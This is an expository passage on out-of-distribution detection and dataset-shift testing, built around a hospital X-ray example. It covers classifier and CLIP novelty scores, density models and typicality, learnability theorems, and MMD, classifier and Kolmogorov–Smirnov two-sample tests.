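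Some of this sensitivity exists before any training. The same researchers ran the scores on five networks with random weights. With no training data to make some inputs familiar and others foreign, the AUROC should be about 0.5. It was for new classes, but the scores still tended to rate blurry images as foreign and noisy images as familiar.

This is a problem for a hospital that wants its model to keep reading images from a new scanner. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by counting blurred, redrawn and newly collected images of ImageNet's classes as familiar. The near AUROC of the top probability fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other methods also lost more than ten points. A method that trains the network on a two-level hierarchy of classes lost the least, falling from 0.729 to 0.662.

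### Architecture, training recipe and type of shift

A more accurate classifier isn't necessarily a better detector. Zhang and colleagues tested two vision transformers, a newer type of network, which classified about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the convolutional network. Detection didn't clearly improve. The detection method ASH did much worse on the transformers, probably because its designers developed it on convolutional networks.

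The training recipe also matters, even when the architecture stays the same. AugMix, which trains the network on randomly altered and blended versions of each image, raised the near AUROC of ASH on ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822, the highest that Zhang and colleagues recorded. It raised the near AUROC of the top probability by only 0.015. AugMix may help because varied training images make the network rely less on incidental patterns, such as fine texture, that foreign images may share. Training methods designed to improve detection helped on CIFAR-10 but generally not on ImageNet.

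*A Systematic Analysis* summarises a larger comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, who applied 21 detectors to 56 ImageNet networks that shared one architecture but were trained differently. No detector was best for every training recipe. Average detection improved with the networks' accuracy up to the standard recipe, then declined slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as training on mixtures of two images.

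*A Systematic Analysis* (2025, revised 2026) compares 22 scores on smaller datasets. On convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit worked best on foreign images that resembled the training data, while scores based on class centres and decision boundaries did better as the images became less similar to it. On fine-tuned transformers, the best scores more often used residuals, as ViM does.

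The study links these differences to *neural collapse*, the tendency of a well-trained network to pull the features of each class towards a single point and to align those points with the weights of its last layer. The convolutional networks it tested showed strong collapse, and the transformers showed much less. The two researchers then used measurements of collapse alone to predict a shortlist of scores that would suit a network of another architecture. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice. However, each shortlist had about eight scores, and the user would still have to choose among them. Compared with random shortlists of the same length, which are a fairer baseline, the gap was about 36% smaller for near and mid images and 65% smaller for far ones. On 47 ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlists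 did about as well as random ones.

The ranking changes again if the shift is something other than a new class. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) tested five types of shift: new classes, images that an attacker has altered to cause errors, computer-generated images, corruptions such as snow and noise, and photographs showing two familiar classes. On a transformer, the Mahalanobis distance averaged over all layers had an AUROC of 0.956 for corruptions but 0.261 for two-class photographs, which it usually rated as more familiar than ordinary ones. The top probability had an AUROC of 0.719 for two-class photographs, presumably because the classifier divides the probability between two plausible answers. A model that combined several scores raised the average AUROC over the five types to 0.844, from 0.776 for the best single score. On a convolutional network,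 the gain was only 0.02.

### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that no better formula will fix these failures. Feature scores measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, and logit scores measure how uncertain the network is about which of its labels to assign. Neither measures whether the image came from a different source, which is what the hospital wants to know. An image from a new source can have ordinary features and receive a confident label, while one from a familiar source can have unusual features or receive an uncertain label.

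Classifier scores fail mainly because a classifier learns what separates its own classes from one another. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, and the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. Logit scores can't recover the missing information, because the network computes the logits from the same features. In a second experiment, a small network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

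These are toy classifiers, and a network with 1,000 classes has to learn far more details. To find out how much information such networks retain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of four ImageNet networks. They gave it examples of both familiar and foreign images, then tested it on held-out ones. A real detector never gets foreign examples in advance. The oracle still confused many images from the cleaner foreign set of Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky. Its shortfall from a perfect AUROC, which Li and colleagues call "irreducible error", remained above five points even for the largest network they tried, a version of DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabelled images.

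"Irreducible" is too strong. The oracle could draw only a flat boundary between familiar and foreign features, and a curved one might do better. It also used only the final features, while earlier layers may preserve details that later layers discard. The experiment does show that much of the relevant information is missing from the features most detectors use, or is hard to extract from them.

Another part of the error arises because the detector can't identify which features to compare. Li and colleagues pooled features from familiar and foreign inputs, found the main directions in which they vary, and calculated the Mahalanobis distance using only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. On the transformers it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle, so the features already contained the useful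 information, but irrelevant directions had obscured it.

The hospital couldn't make that selection before seeing the new disease, and selecting directions for a different disease might make detection worse, since directions chosen to detect one foreign dataset made others harder to detect. Some of the 10 points may still be obtainable without foreign images. Müller and Hein improved detection with the same distance on most networks by scaling the feature vectors to equal length, and Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't include that correction.

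Logit scores can mistake familiar images for foreign ones and foreign images for familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the network rightly gives no single label high confidence. Logit scores barely separated these photographs from foreign images, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The network labeled pictures of striped patterns, which belong to no ImageNet class, so confidently that detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three foreign datasets, a threshold on the top probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of foreign ones.

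Li and colleagues extend the argument to two common remedies, one of which is ensembling. An ensemble measures uncertainty about which network is right, and they argue that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though foreign images remain just as different from the training data. They tested this by classifying airplanes, dogs and trucks from fixed features and estimating the uncertainty of the last layer, and detection got worse with more training data. The result is weaker evidence about ensembles of whole networks, because even unlimited familiar images may not determine how a network treats images unlike any of them.

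Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It identified bottles and cans as foreign but often missed hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Three replies

One reply to Li and colleagues is that the scores often work. ASH reaches an AUROC of 0.957 on far ImageNet images, and a score can be useful even if it doesn't measure quite what the user wants. Li and colleagues accept that these methods can do reasonably well on benchmarks. They show that distance and uncertainty don't have to track foreign origin, but only experiments can reveal how often they fail to. So far, failures are frequent for near images and less common for far ones. They can also be hard to predict, since the scores can fail on striped patterns that look nothing like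 most ImageNet photographs. The good results on far images are of limited use to the hospital, because its new disease would produce near images.

Outlier exposure, which trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on foreign examples, seems to meet the argument more directly because the training rewards learning what separates familiar from foreign. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC on near images of 0.883 with outlier exposure and 0.803 with the top probability of an ordinary network. But the foreign training images closely resembled one of the near test sets. On far images, outlier exposure reached 0.814, slightly below the 0.824 of nearest-neighbour distance, which uses no foreign training images.

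Outlier exposure also reduced accuracy in a way that an ordinary accuracy check could miss. Li and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered or newly collected images of familiar classes. They also report a loss on unaltered images, but Zhang and colleagues, using much the same training set-up, saw accuracy on those fall only from 95.1% to 94.6%. A hospital that tested its retrained model only on images from the old scanner might not notice how much worse it had become on images from the new one.

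The third reply is that a detector should flag wrong diagnoses, because those are what matter to patients, and ignore foreign origin when it does no harm. The simplest score, the top probability, did best by this standard when Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with new classes and measured how well nine scores found the images that the classifier got wrong. The top probability had the highest AUROC, 0.869, while the largest logit had 0.841. The largest logit had been slightly better at finding new classes, although the two scores ranked the foreign images almost identically. Its small advantage came from rating misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar, which also made it worse at catching errors.

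This reply answers about half of the objection to logit scores. Flagging a familiar X-ray because the classifier finds it ambiguous is a false alarm for someone looking for new diseases, but a useful warning for someone looking for errors. Some of Li and colleagues' examples also seem less damaging if the goal is to catch errors. They tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and it accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from a dataset based on image captions. That dataset uses the same three answers as the training data, so accepting a pair was a mistake only if the model judged it incorrectly.

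When a network confidently labels a foreign image, such as a dog, as a truck, its confidence score misses both the foreign input and the error. Finding errors is also not enough if the hospital wants to collect cases of the new disease and add it to the list of diagnoses. Li and colleagues advise deciding first whether a system should cope with a change or report it. Designers often try to keep a network's output the same when only the style of the image changes, and the better they succeed, the less that output can reveal about the change.

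### Vision-language models and the meaning of "outside"

Training on a fixed list of diagnoses does little to make a classifier learn anything beyond them. CLIP instead learned from a wide variety of images paired with text. One network turns images into vectors, another does the same for text, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. To classify an image, the user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP calculates the cosine similarity between the image's vector and each description's vector. It then divides the similarities by a small temperature τ and applies softmax to turn them into probabilities. This is called *zero-shot* classification because the user doesn't train the model on examples of the classes. The simplest novelty score is again the top probability.

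Suppose the user lists only "cat" and "dog", and τ is 0.01. A photograph of a dog might have similarities of 0.28 to "dog" and 0.20 to "cat", which gives a top probability of 0.9997. A fox might have similarities of 0.24 and 0.22, which gives 0.88, so the fox looks more novel. But a photograph of a bridge might have similarities of 0.15 and 0.10, which gives 0.993. The bridge fits neither description, yet it scores as more familiar than the fox because the gap between its two similarities is larger. Using the largest similarity as the score would correctly rank the bridge, at 0.15, as the most novel of the three. Much broader training doesn't remove this weakness, because the probability still compares the classes only with each other.

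Zhang and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet. CLIP was considerably better at detecting far images, even when altered pictures counted as familiar. The results for near images were mixed. The researchers thought it was too early to draw conclusions, since most existing scores don't work with zero-shot CLIP. DINOv2, with a linear classifier trained on its features, beat the ImageNet transformer in every comparison.

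It is less clear what such results show about novelty. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as OOD if almost all of its probability lies where a reference distribution has almost none. For the hospital's classifier, the natural reference is its training set. For CLIP, researchers usually take the user's list of classes as the reference, so an image that counts as OOD may still resemble many in CLIP's training data.

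Li and colleagues found signs of this effect when they compared 54 networks. Some had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the cleaner foreign set comes, before training on ImageNet. These networks detected the foreign images far better than others of similar accuracy. They had very probably already learned to recognise many of the "new" classes. The result shows that earlier training can help a network detect that an object isn't on the current list, which is useful when the hospital's list leaves out a known disease.

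It is not evidence that the network would detect a disease absent from its training data. Testing that in a model trained on much of the web requires images of things too recent to be in that data. Even then, an X-ray of a new disease mostly shows ribs, heart and lung tissue, which may appear in many of the training images.

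## Density models and the limits of learning to detect the unseen

A classifier learns mainly what separates its diagnoses from one another, whereas a *density model* learns from X-rays without labels and is meant to capture everything about how they vary. It estimates p(x), the density of the distribution that produced the training images. The natural novelty score is −log p(x), so the hospital would flag the X-rays to which the model assigns the lowest density.

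### Foreign images with higher likelihood

A density is a probability per unit of volume, so the probability of a region depends on its size as well as its density. Several kinds of neural network can estimate densities. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities. A variational autoencoder compresses the image into a code and gives an approximate value. A *flow*, such as Glow, applies an invertible function f that turns an image into a vector z, which should follow a standard bell curve. Its log-density is exact:

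log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the log-density of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher on average. A detector that flags low densities would therefore accept house numbers more readily than new CIFAR-10 images.

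PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 also gave images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models hardly changed the result. Images of a single uniform colour received the highest densities. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a model describes one pixel value with a bell curve of mean 0 and variance σ². Inputs with mean 0 and variance s² then have an average log-density of

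−½ log(2πσ²) − s²/(2σ²)

Familiar inputs have variance s² = σ², so any inputs with the same mean and a smaller variance score higher, whatever they show. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 images but vary less. Summed over the pixels, their variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues extended this reasoning to a simplified Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. Their approximation, which assumes the two datasets have equal means, predicts a higher density for house numbers than for photographs, whatever the network's weights. Though crude, it also correctly predicts that making photographs greyer raises their density. A hospital's density model might likewise rate a low-contrast X-ray as more familiar than an ordinary one.

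### Why samples avoid the densest point

A foreign image can have a high density even if the model has learned the right distribution. Suppose an image consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density is

log p(x) = −500 log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, where all 1,000 numbers are zero. In a random sample, however, the squares of the numbers average about 1, so ‖x‖² is close to 1,000 and the distance is close to √1000, or 31.6. Nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34 from the centre.

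The log-density at the centre is 1000/2 = 500 *nats* higher than at distance 31.6 (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), so the density is higher by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷. Samples still almost never land near the centre, because that region has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions divides its volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, which far outweighs the gain in density. The probability that a sample lands within 15.8 of the centre is less than 10⁻⁸³.

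The quantity −log p(x) measures how surprising an input is under the model. Its average over samples is the *entropy* H, which here is about 1,419 nats. The **typical set** contains the inputs whose surprise is close to that average:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For this bell curve, the constants cancel and the condition becomes ½|1000 − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε. If ε is 50 nats, the typical set is a shell between distances 30 and 33.2 from the centre, and it contains about 97% of samples. The centre itself has a surprise of only 919 nats, so it lies far outside the set and is suspicious because it is too likely.

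The definition extends to a sequence of N inputs by replacing −log p(x) with the average surprise of the sequence. As N grows, this average converges to H, so almost every long sequence of familiar inputs is typical, even for a small ε.

### Typicality tests

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that images of house numbers resemble the centre of a high-dimensional bell curve, where density is highest but samples almost never fall. Their CIFAR-10 model gave these images a high density but never generated anything like them. They therefore proposed flagging a batch of images if its average log-density is too high or too low.

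The test estimates H from the training images. It then repeatedly draws batches from familiar images kept out of training, records how far each batch's average surprise is from H, and sets ε to a high quantile of those differences. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of about 1%, the test caught 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten.

A standard t-test comparing the batch's average log-likelihood with that of familiar images did about equally well, detecting 44% of pairs and all batches of ten. Most of the improvement over the original score therefore seems to come from treating unusually high likelihoods as suspicious, which doesn't require the theory of typical sets.

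The test fails when foreign images have likelihoods similar to those of familiar ones. With a PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images of letters, no more than its intended false alarm rate. With a Glow model trained on faces, the average surprise of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the estimated entropy than that of new faces, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR-10 images while accepting the faces.

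The 1,000-dimensional example shows the same weakness. A point with one coordinate at 31.6 and the other 999 at zero lies at the typical distance, so the test accepts it, although a value 31.6 standard deviations from the mean would practically never occur. The test uses only an image's likelihood, so it can't distinguish between images that have the same likelihood for different reasons. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalises the test and reports good results on the earlier benchmarks. It concludes that a failed likelihood test isn't clear evidence of a badly fitted model.

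Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath doubt that typicality explains the failures at all. They find it implausible that the relevant foreign images lie in high-likelihood regions of the true distribution, and argue that tiny errors in the estimated density can cause detection to fail even if familiar and foreign images never overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) summarises their argument. The bell curve doesn't settle this dispute, because it proves only that a perfect model could give atypical inputs a high density, not that image models fail for this reason.

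### Density depends on the coordinates

A perfect density model would still have another problem, because the density of an image depends on how someone chooses to record it. If an invertible function f re-expresses the data, then

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

where the left side is the density in the new coordinates. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together, although the images themselves stay the same.

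Suppose the hospital records the overall brightness of each X-ray as a number x between 0 and 1, with density 2x. An image with brightness 0.8 has a density of 1.6, and one with brightness 0.2 has a density of 0.4, so the darker image looks more novel. If the software records x² instead, every image has a density of 1. If it records x⁴, the density becomes 1/(2x²), which is 0.78 for the brighter image and 12.5 for the darker one. The brighter image now looks more novel, even though the X-rays are the same.

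Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that in any number of dimensions, transforming the data with an invertible function can change how points rank by density. Under weak conditions, one such function spreads the distribution evenly over a cube. All points then have the same density, and a typicality test accepts them all. Other functions can rank the points in almost any order. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) constructs a case in which the anomalies move to where the ordinary data are dense, so a search for low density misses them.

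The choice of coordinates also affects the puzzle of the 1,000-dimensional bell curve. If its points are described by direction and distance r from the centre, the density gains a factor of r⁹⁹⁹. The density over distance then peaks near r = 31.6, and the centre looks improbable.

Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, with unlimited data, an anomaly detector should give the same answer under any continuous invertible re-expression of the data. One could object that the choice of coordinates is useful knowledge, since a radiologist may have good reasons to care about differences on one brightness scale and not another. They don't reject such knowledge, but they want designers to state it openly instead of leaving it implicit in a default file format.

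The choice of coordinates can't fully explain the house-number result, however. Digital images have a finite set of pixel values, so each exact image has a probability that stays the same however the values are re-expressed. The PixelCNN in the 2018 experiments computes these probabilities, and it still assigned higher ones to the house numbers than to images like those it was trained on.

### Likelihood ratios and diffusion scores

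Comparing two densities removes the dependence on coordinates. If q(x) is the density of novel images, the score

log q(x) − log p(x)

stays the same under re-expression, because both densities change by the same factor. This is also the best possible score for telling the two distributions apart, but the hospital doesn't know q. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, Ren and colleagues (2019) built a substitute by training a second model on perturbed versions of the familiar data. The second model should capture general background properties of the images, including the advantage of flat and simple ones, so that subtracting its log-density from the first model's leaves what is specific to the familiar data.

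A density ratio can perform worse than plain density if its substitute for the distribution of novel inputs is wrong. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the designer expects novel inputs to follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The ratio then rises with x, and its AUROC is 0.92 if the designer is right. If the novel inputs are actually centered on −2, the AUROC falls to 0.08, because in most pairs of one familiar and one novel input, the ratio scores the familiar one as more novel. Plain density has an AUROC of about 0.86 in both cases. A hospital trying to detect a disease that nobody has described can't check in which direction its substitute is wrong.

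Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, can also be used to score an image's novelty by how badly they predict noise added to it. This score doesn't require calculating a density, but Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can fail severely at detecting images from outside the training distribution. One possible reason is that noise is easy to separate from a smooth image, whether or not the image is familiar. Their result concerns one kind of diffusion score, and scores based on reconstructing the image might behave differently.

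### What learnability means

Learning theorists ask whether any method could detect novelty after training only on familiar data. Fang and colleagues define a *domain* as a distribution of familiar inputs, a distribution of novel inputs and the share α of inputs that are novel when the system is in use. The learner is given n labelled familiar examples and chooses a classifier h from a fixed set H. Each classifier in H assigns every input to a known diagnosis or to "novel". The *risk* R(h) is the classifier's average loss from wrong answers.

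OOD detection is *learnable* over a collection of domains if a single algorithm A satisfies

E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n)

for every domain in the collection, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. Here S is the training sample, E is the average over possible samples, and inf R(h) is the lowest risk that classifiers in H can approach. The algorithm must get close to the best available classifier, but that classifier may still make many errors. Learnable therefore doesn't mean accurate.

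The risk combines two parts, (1 − α)R_in(h) for familiar inputs and αR_out(h) for novel ones. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be learnable, when α may take any value, only if

inf [(1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h)] = (1 − α) inf R_in(h) + α inf R_out(h)

for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1. On the right, one classifier may be best for familiar inputs and another for novel inputs. On the left, a single classifier has to handle both. The two sides are equal only if some classifier can come arbitrarily close to the best result on both at once.

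This condition is necessary because familiar examples contain no information about α, so the algorithm must choose the same classifier whether novel inputs will be rare or common. To do well in both situations, that classifier has to be nearly the best for familiar inputs and nearly the best for novel ones.

### Why overlap rules out perfect detection

Suppose a patchy shadow appears in 10% of familiar X-rays and 40% of X-rays of the new disease, and the images with this shadow are identical across the two groups. All other images are easy to classify. If the detector labels images with the shadow as familiar, it misses 40% of the new cases. If it labels them as new, it raises a false alarm on 10% of the familiar ones. No detector that uses only the image can avoid both kinds of error.

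The example also violates the necessary condition. A classifier that never outputs "novel" can have zero risk on familiar images, and one that always does has zero risk on novel images, so the right side is zero. If every error has a loss of 1, the left side is the smaller of 0.1(1 − α) and 0.4α, which is 0.05 when half of the images are novel. The best decision switches from accepting the shadow to rejecting it as α rises past 0.2. Fang and colleagues prove that any such overlap makes detection unlearnable if one classifier in H could achieve zero risk on familiar inputs and another could on novel inputs. They also prove similar impossibility results for AUROC.

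This result depends partly on not knowing α. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, define learnability with α known in advance and note that detection can then be learnable despite overlap. In the shadow example, an algorithm that knows the share of novel images can make the better choice but still can't eliminate the errors.

### Which assumptions make detection learnable

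Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that detection is learnable whenever H contains a perfect classifier for every domain and ordinary classification with H is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri disprove this with a set of simple classifiers, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. No algorithm can tell from a sample of familiar numbers which unseen number is novel. If the only assumption is that familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every domain. When 10% of inputs are novel, that limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input.

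A gap between familiar and novel inputs makes the problem easier. If every novel X-ray differs from every familiar one by more than a known distance τ, the hospital can accept images within τ of a training image and reject all others. It will never accept a novel image, and its false alarms will become rarer as it collects more training images. Fang and colleagues show that the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues also approaches the best possible result when such a gap exists, the input space is compact, and the familiar classes are themselves learnable.

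The hospital may or may not be able to know in advance how many training images it will need. Suppose each image is a single number, τ is 1, and familiar values span a range no wider than 10. The hospital can divide the range into ten sections of width 1 and accept everything in a section once it has one training image from it. With 1,000 training images, the expected false alarm rate is at most about 0.4%, however the familiar images are distributed. This is **uniform learnability**, which means that one sample size is enough for every domain in the collection.

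Without a limit on the range, familiar images could be spread over a million sections, and 1,000 training images would leave nearly all of those sections uncovered. Under **non-uniform learnability**, the algorithm still stops after a finite number of images and gives an answer that meets the required error, but no single number set in advance is enough for every hospital.

Garov and Chaudhuri find that detection is non-uniformly learnable under several assumptions, even when it isn't uniformly learnable. The table summarises their results for inputs with at least two dimensions.

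| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap larger than τ | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and a limit on how abruptly the familiar or the novel density can change | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and a convex familiar region (no dents or holes) | No | No |
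| No overlap, a convex familiar region, and a familiar distribution that has a density | Yes | No, even if the region has a known maximum size |

The limit on abrupt changes in density is useful for novel images that resemble familiar ones, such as those of a new lung disease, because it doesn't require a gap between the two. If the density of familiar images has to fade gradually to zero before the novel region begins, only a small share of them can lie near the border. A detector can therefore reject images near the border with few false alarms.

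Fang and colleagues identify other conditions under which detection is learnable. With bounded inputs and finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable if each familiar distribution has a classifier that performs nearly as well as possible both on it and on all the novel distributions that might accompany it. When familiar and novel data don't overlap, detection is learnable with a sufficiently large fully connected network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so the guarantee may require far more training data than anyone could collect.

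### From the theorems to a working detector

An impossibility theorem means that no algorithm works on every domain in a large collection, including domains built to defeat it, so detection may still be possible for a particular hospital. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between familiar and novel images. That would fit the better results on far images, although their theorems don't test it.

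The positive theorems also have practical limits. If the example with ten sections were extended to images with 1,000 features, even two sections per feature would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sections, too many for the same argument to give a useful sample size. The hospital also can't use familiar X-rays to verify a gap of τ, because the gap depends on a disease it has never seen.

Fang and colleagues regard their results as theoretical support for the top probability, ODIN's temperature scaling and the energy score. The support is limited because the theorems are about whether some algorithm can find suitable network weights for these scores. They do not show that ordinary training to tell diagnoses apart will find them.

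## Testing whether a batch of data has changed

A rise in pneumonia from 10% to 20% of the hospital's cases can't be detected from a single X-ray, but it is obvious in a batch of 1,000 patients. The number with pneumonia rises from about 100 to about 200, and chance alone rarely changes it by more than 20. Confirmed diagnoses may arrive late or never, so the comparison usually has to use the images themselves.

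*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) studied subgroup shifts using photographs of the retina in three grades of quality. The researchers simulated a shift by drawing the new batch only from the lowest grade. The original data contained all three grades, so no individual photograph was out of distribution. A model that graded eye disease was right on 84.5% of the lowest-grade photographs and 86.8% of the whole collection. The best test detected the shift almost every time with 100 photographs.

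A **two-sample test** compares n images from the training period, with distribution p, to m recent ones, with distribution q. The older images should again be ones the hospital kept out of training. The null hypothesis is that p = q. The test reduces the two samples to one number, the statistic, and calculates the *p-value*, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. It raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level α, often 0.05. The false alarm rate per batch is then α. The *power* of a test is the probability of an alarm when the distributions differ.

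### Maximum mean discrepancy

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures whether images resemble others from their own sample more than they resemble images from the other sample. It needs a *kernel*, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ)

and set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled samples. The similarity is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones. If x₁ to xₙ are the old images and x′₁ to x′ₘ the new ones, the usual estimate is

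MMD² = [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m(m−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

MMD² is the average similarity among the old images, plus the average among the new ones, minus twice the average similarity between old and new images. Suppose each image is one number, the old values are 0 and 1, the new ones are 2 and 3, and σ is 2. The average similarity is 0.61 within each sample and 0.22 between the samples, so MMD² is about 0.77.

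A *permutation test* shows whether 0.77 is unusually large. If p = q, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the four numbers into pairs was equally likely. The other two ways give −0.64 and −0.12. The observed value is the largest of three, so the p-value is 1/3, and four numbers can never produce a smaller one. With larger samples there are too many divisions to try, so the software shuffles the labels perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 shuffles give a value at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 13/1,001, or about 0.013. The test requires the images to be independent, so a batch full of repeat X-rays of the same patients will cause too many false alarms.

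With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so a large enough sample will reveal any difference. The sample size needed depends on what the hospital compares. Rabanser and colleagues note that kernel tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows, which is a reason to use a network's features instead of raw pixels. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) warns that the same test can give different results on different representations of the same data. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 1,000 images form about 2 million pairs, and two samples of 100,000 form about 20 billion.

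### A classifier for old and new

Another way to compare the samples is to train a classifier to tell them apart. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The hospital takes equal numbers of old and new X-rays, labels them 0 and 1, shuffles them, and splits them into two parts. It trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the other. If nothing has changed, the classifier can't tell old images from new ones, so its accuracy should be close to 50%. In that case, the accuracy on n held-out images approximately follows a bell curve with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

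If the classifier is right on 550 of 1,000 held-out images, its accuracy of 0.55 is about 3.2 standard errors above chance, because the standard error is √(1/4,000), or 0.0158. An accuracy that high would occur less than once in 1,000 unchanged batches.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for the power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power is

Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

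where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. For a true accuracy of 55%, 1,000 held-out images give a power of 94%, but 100 give only 26%. The absence of an alarm in a small batch is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. Images used for training the classifier are also unavailable for testing it, so the hospital has to trade a better classifier against a larger held-out set.

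Counting the classifier's right answers ignores its confidence, so *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the predicted probabilities instead. The odds that an image is new are proportional to q(x)/p(x), so the result approximates a likelihood-ratio test, which would be the most powerful test if both distributions were known. Koch and colleagues similarly compare the classifier's average logit on the two samples. Staff can also look at the X-rays that the classifier most confidently calls new, which often show what has changed.

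### Tests on the model's own outputs

The hospital's diagnostic model already reduces each X-ray to three probabilities, and a simple test can compare each of them separately. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov* (KS) test finds, for every value z, the share of old and of new images with an output below z. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 30% of old X-rays but only 18% of new ones have a tuberculosis probability below 0.1, the statistic is at least 0.12.

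Three tests at the 5% level would raise a false alarm in up to 15% of unchanged batches. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, so a test raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. With 1,000 images in each sample, that requires a gap of about 0.07. The correction is valid no matter how the outputs depend on one another, but it is often too strict. The three probabilities add up to 1, so their tests largely repeat each other, and Koch and colleagues measured false alarm rates well below 5%.

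Testing each variable separately can also miss a change in how the variables are related. Suppose high blood values used to occur mainly in older patients and now occur mainly in younger ones, while the overall distributions of age and blood values stay the same. A KS test on each variable would miss this change, but MMD on both together could detect it.

### Statistical and practical significance

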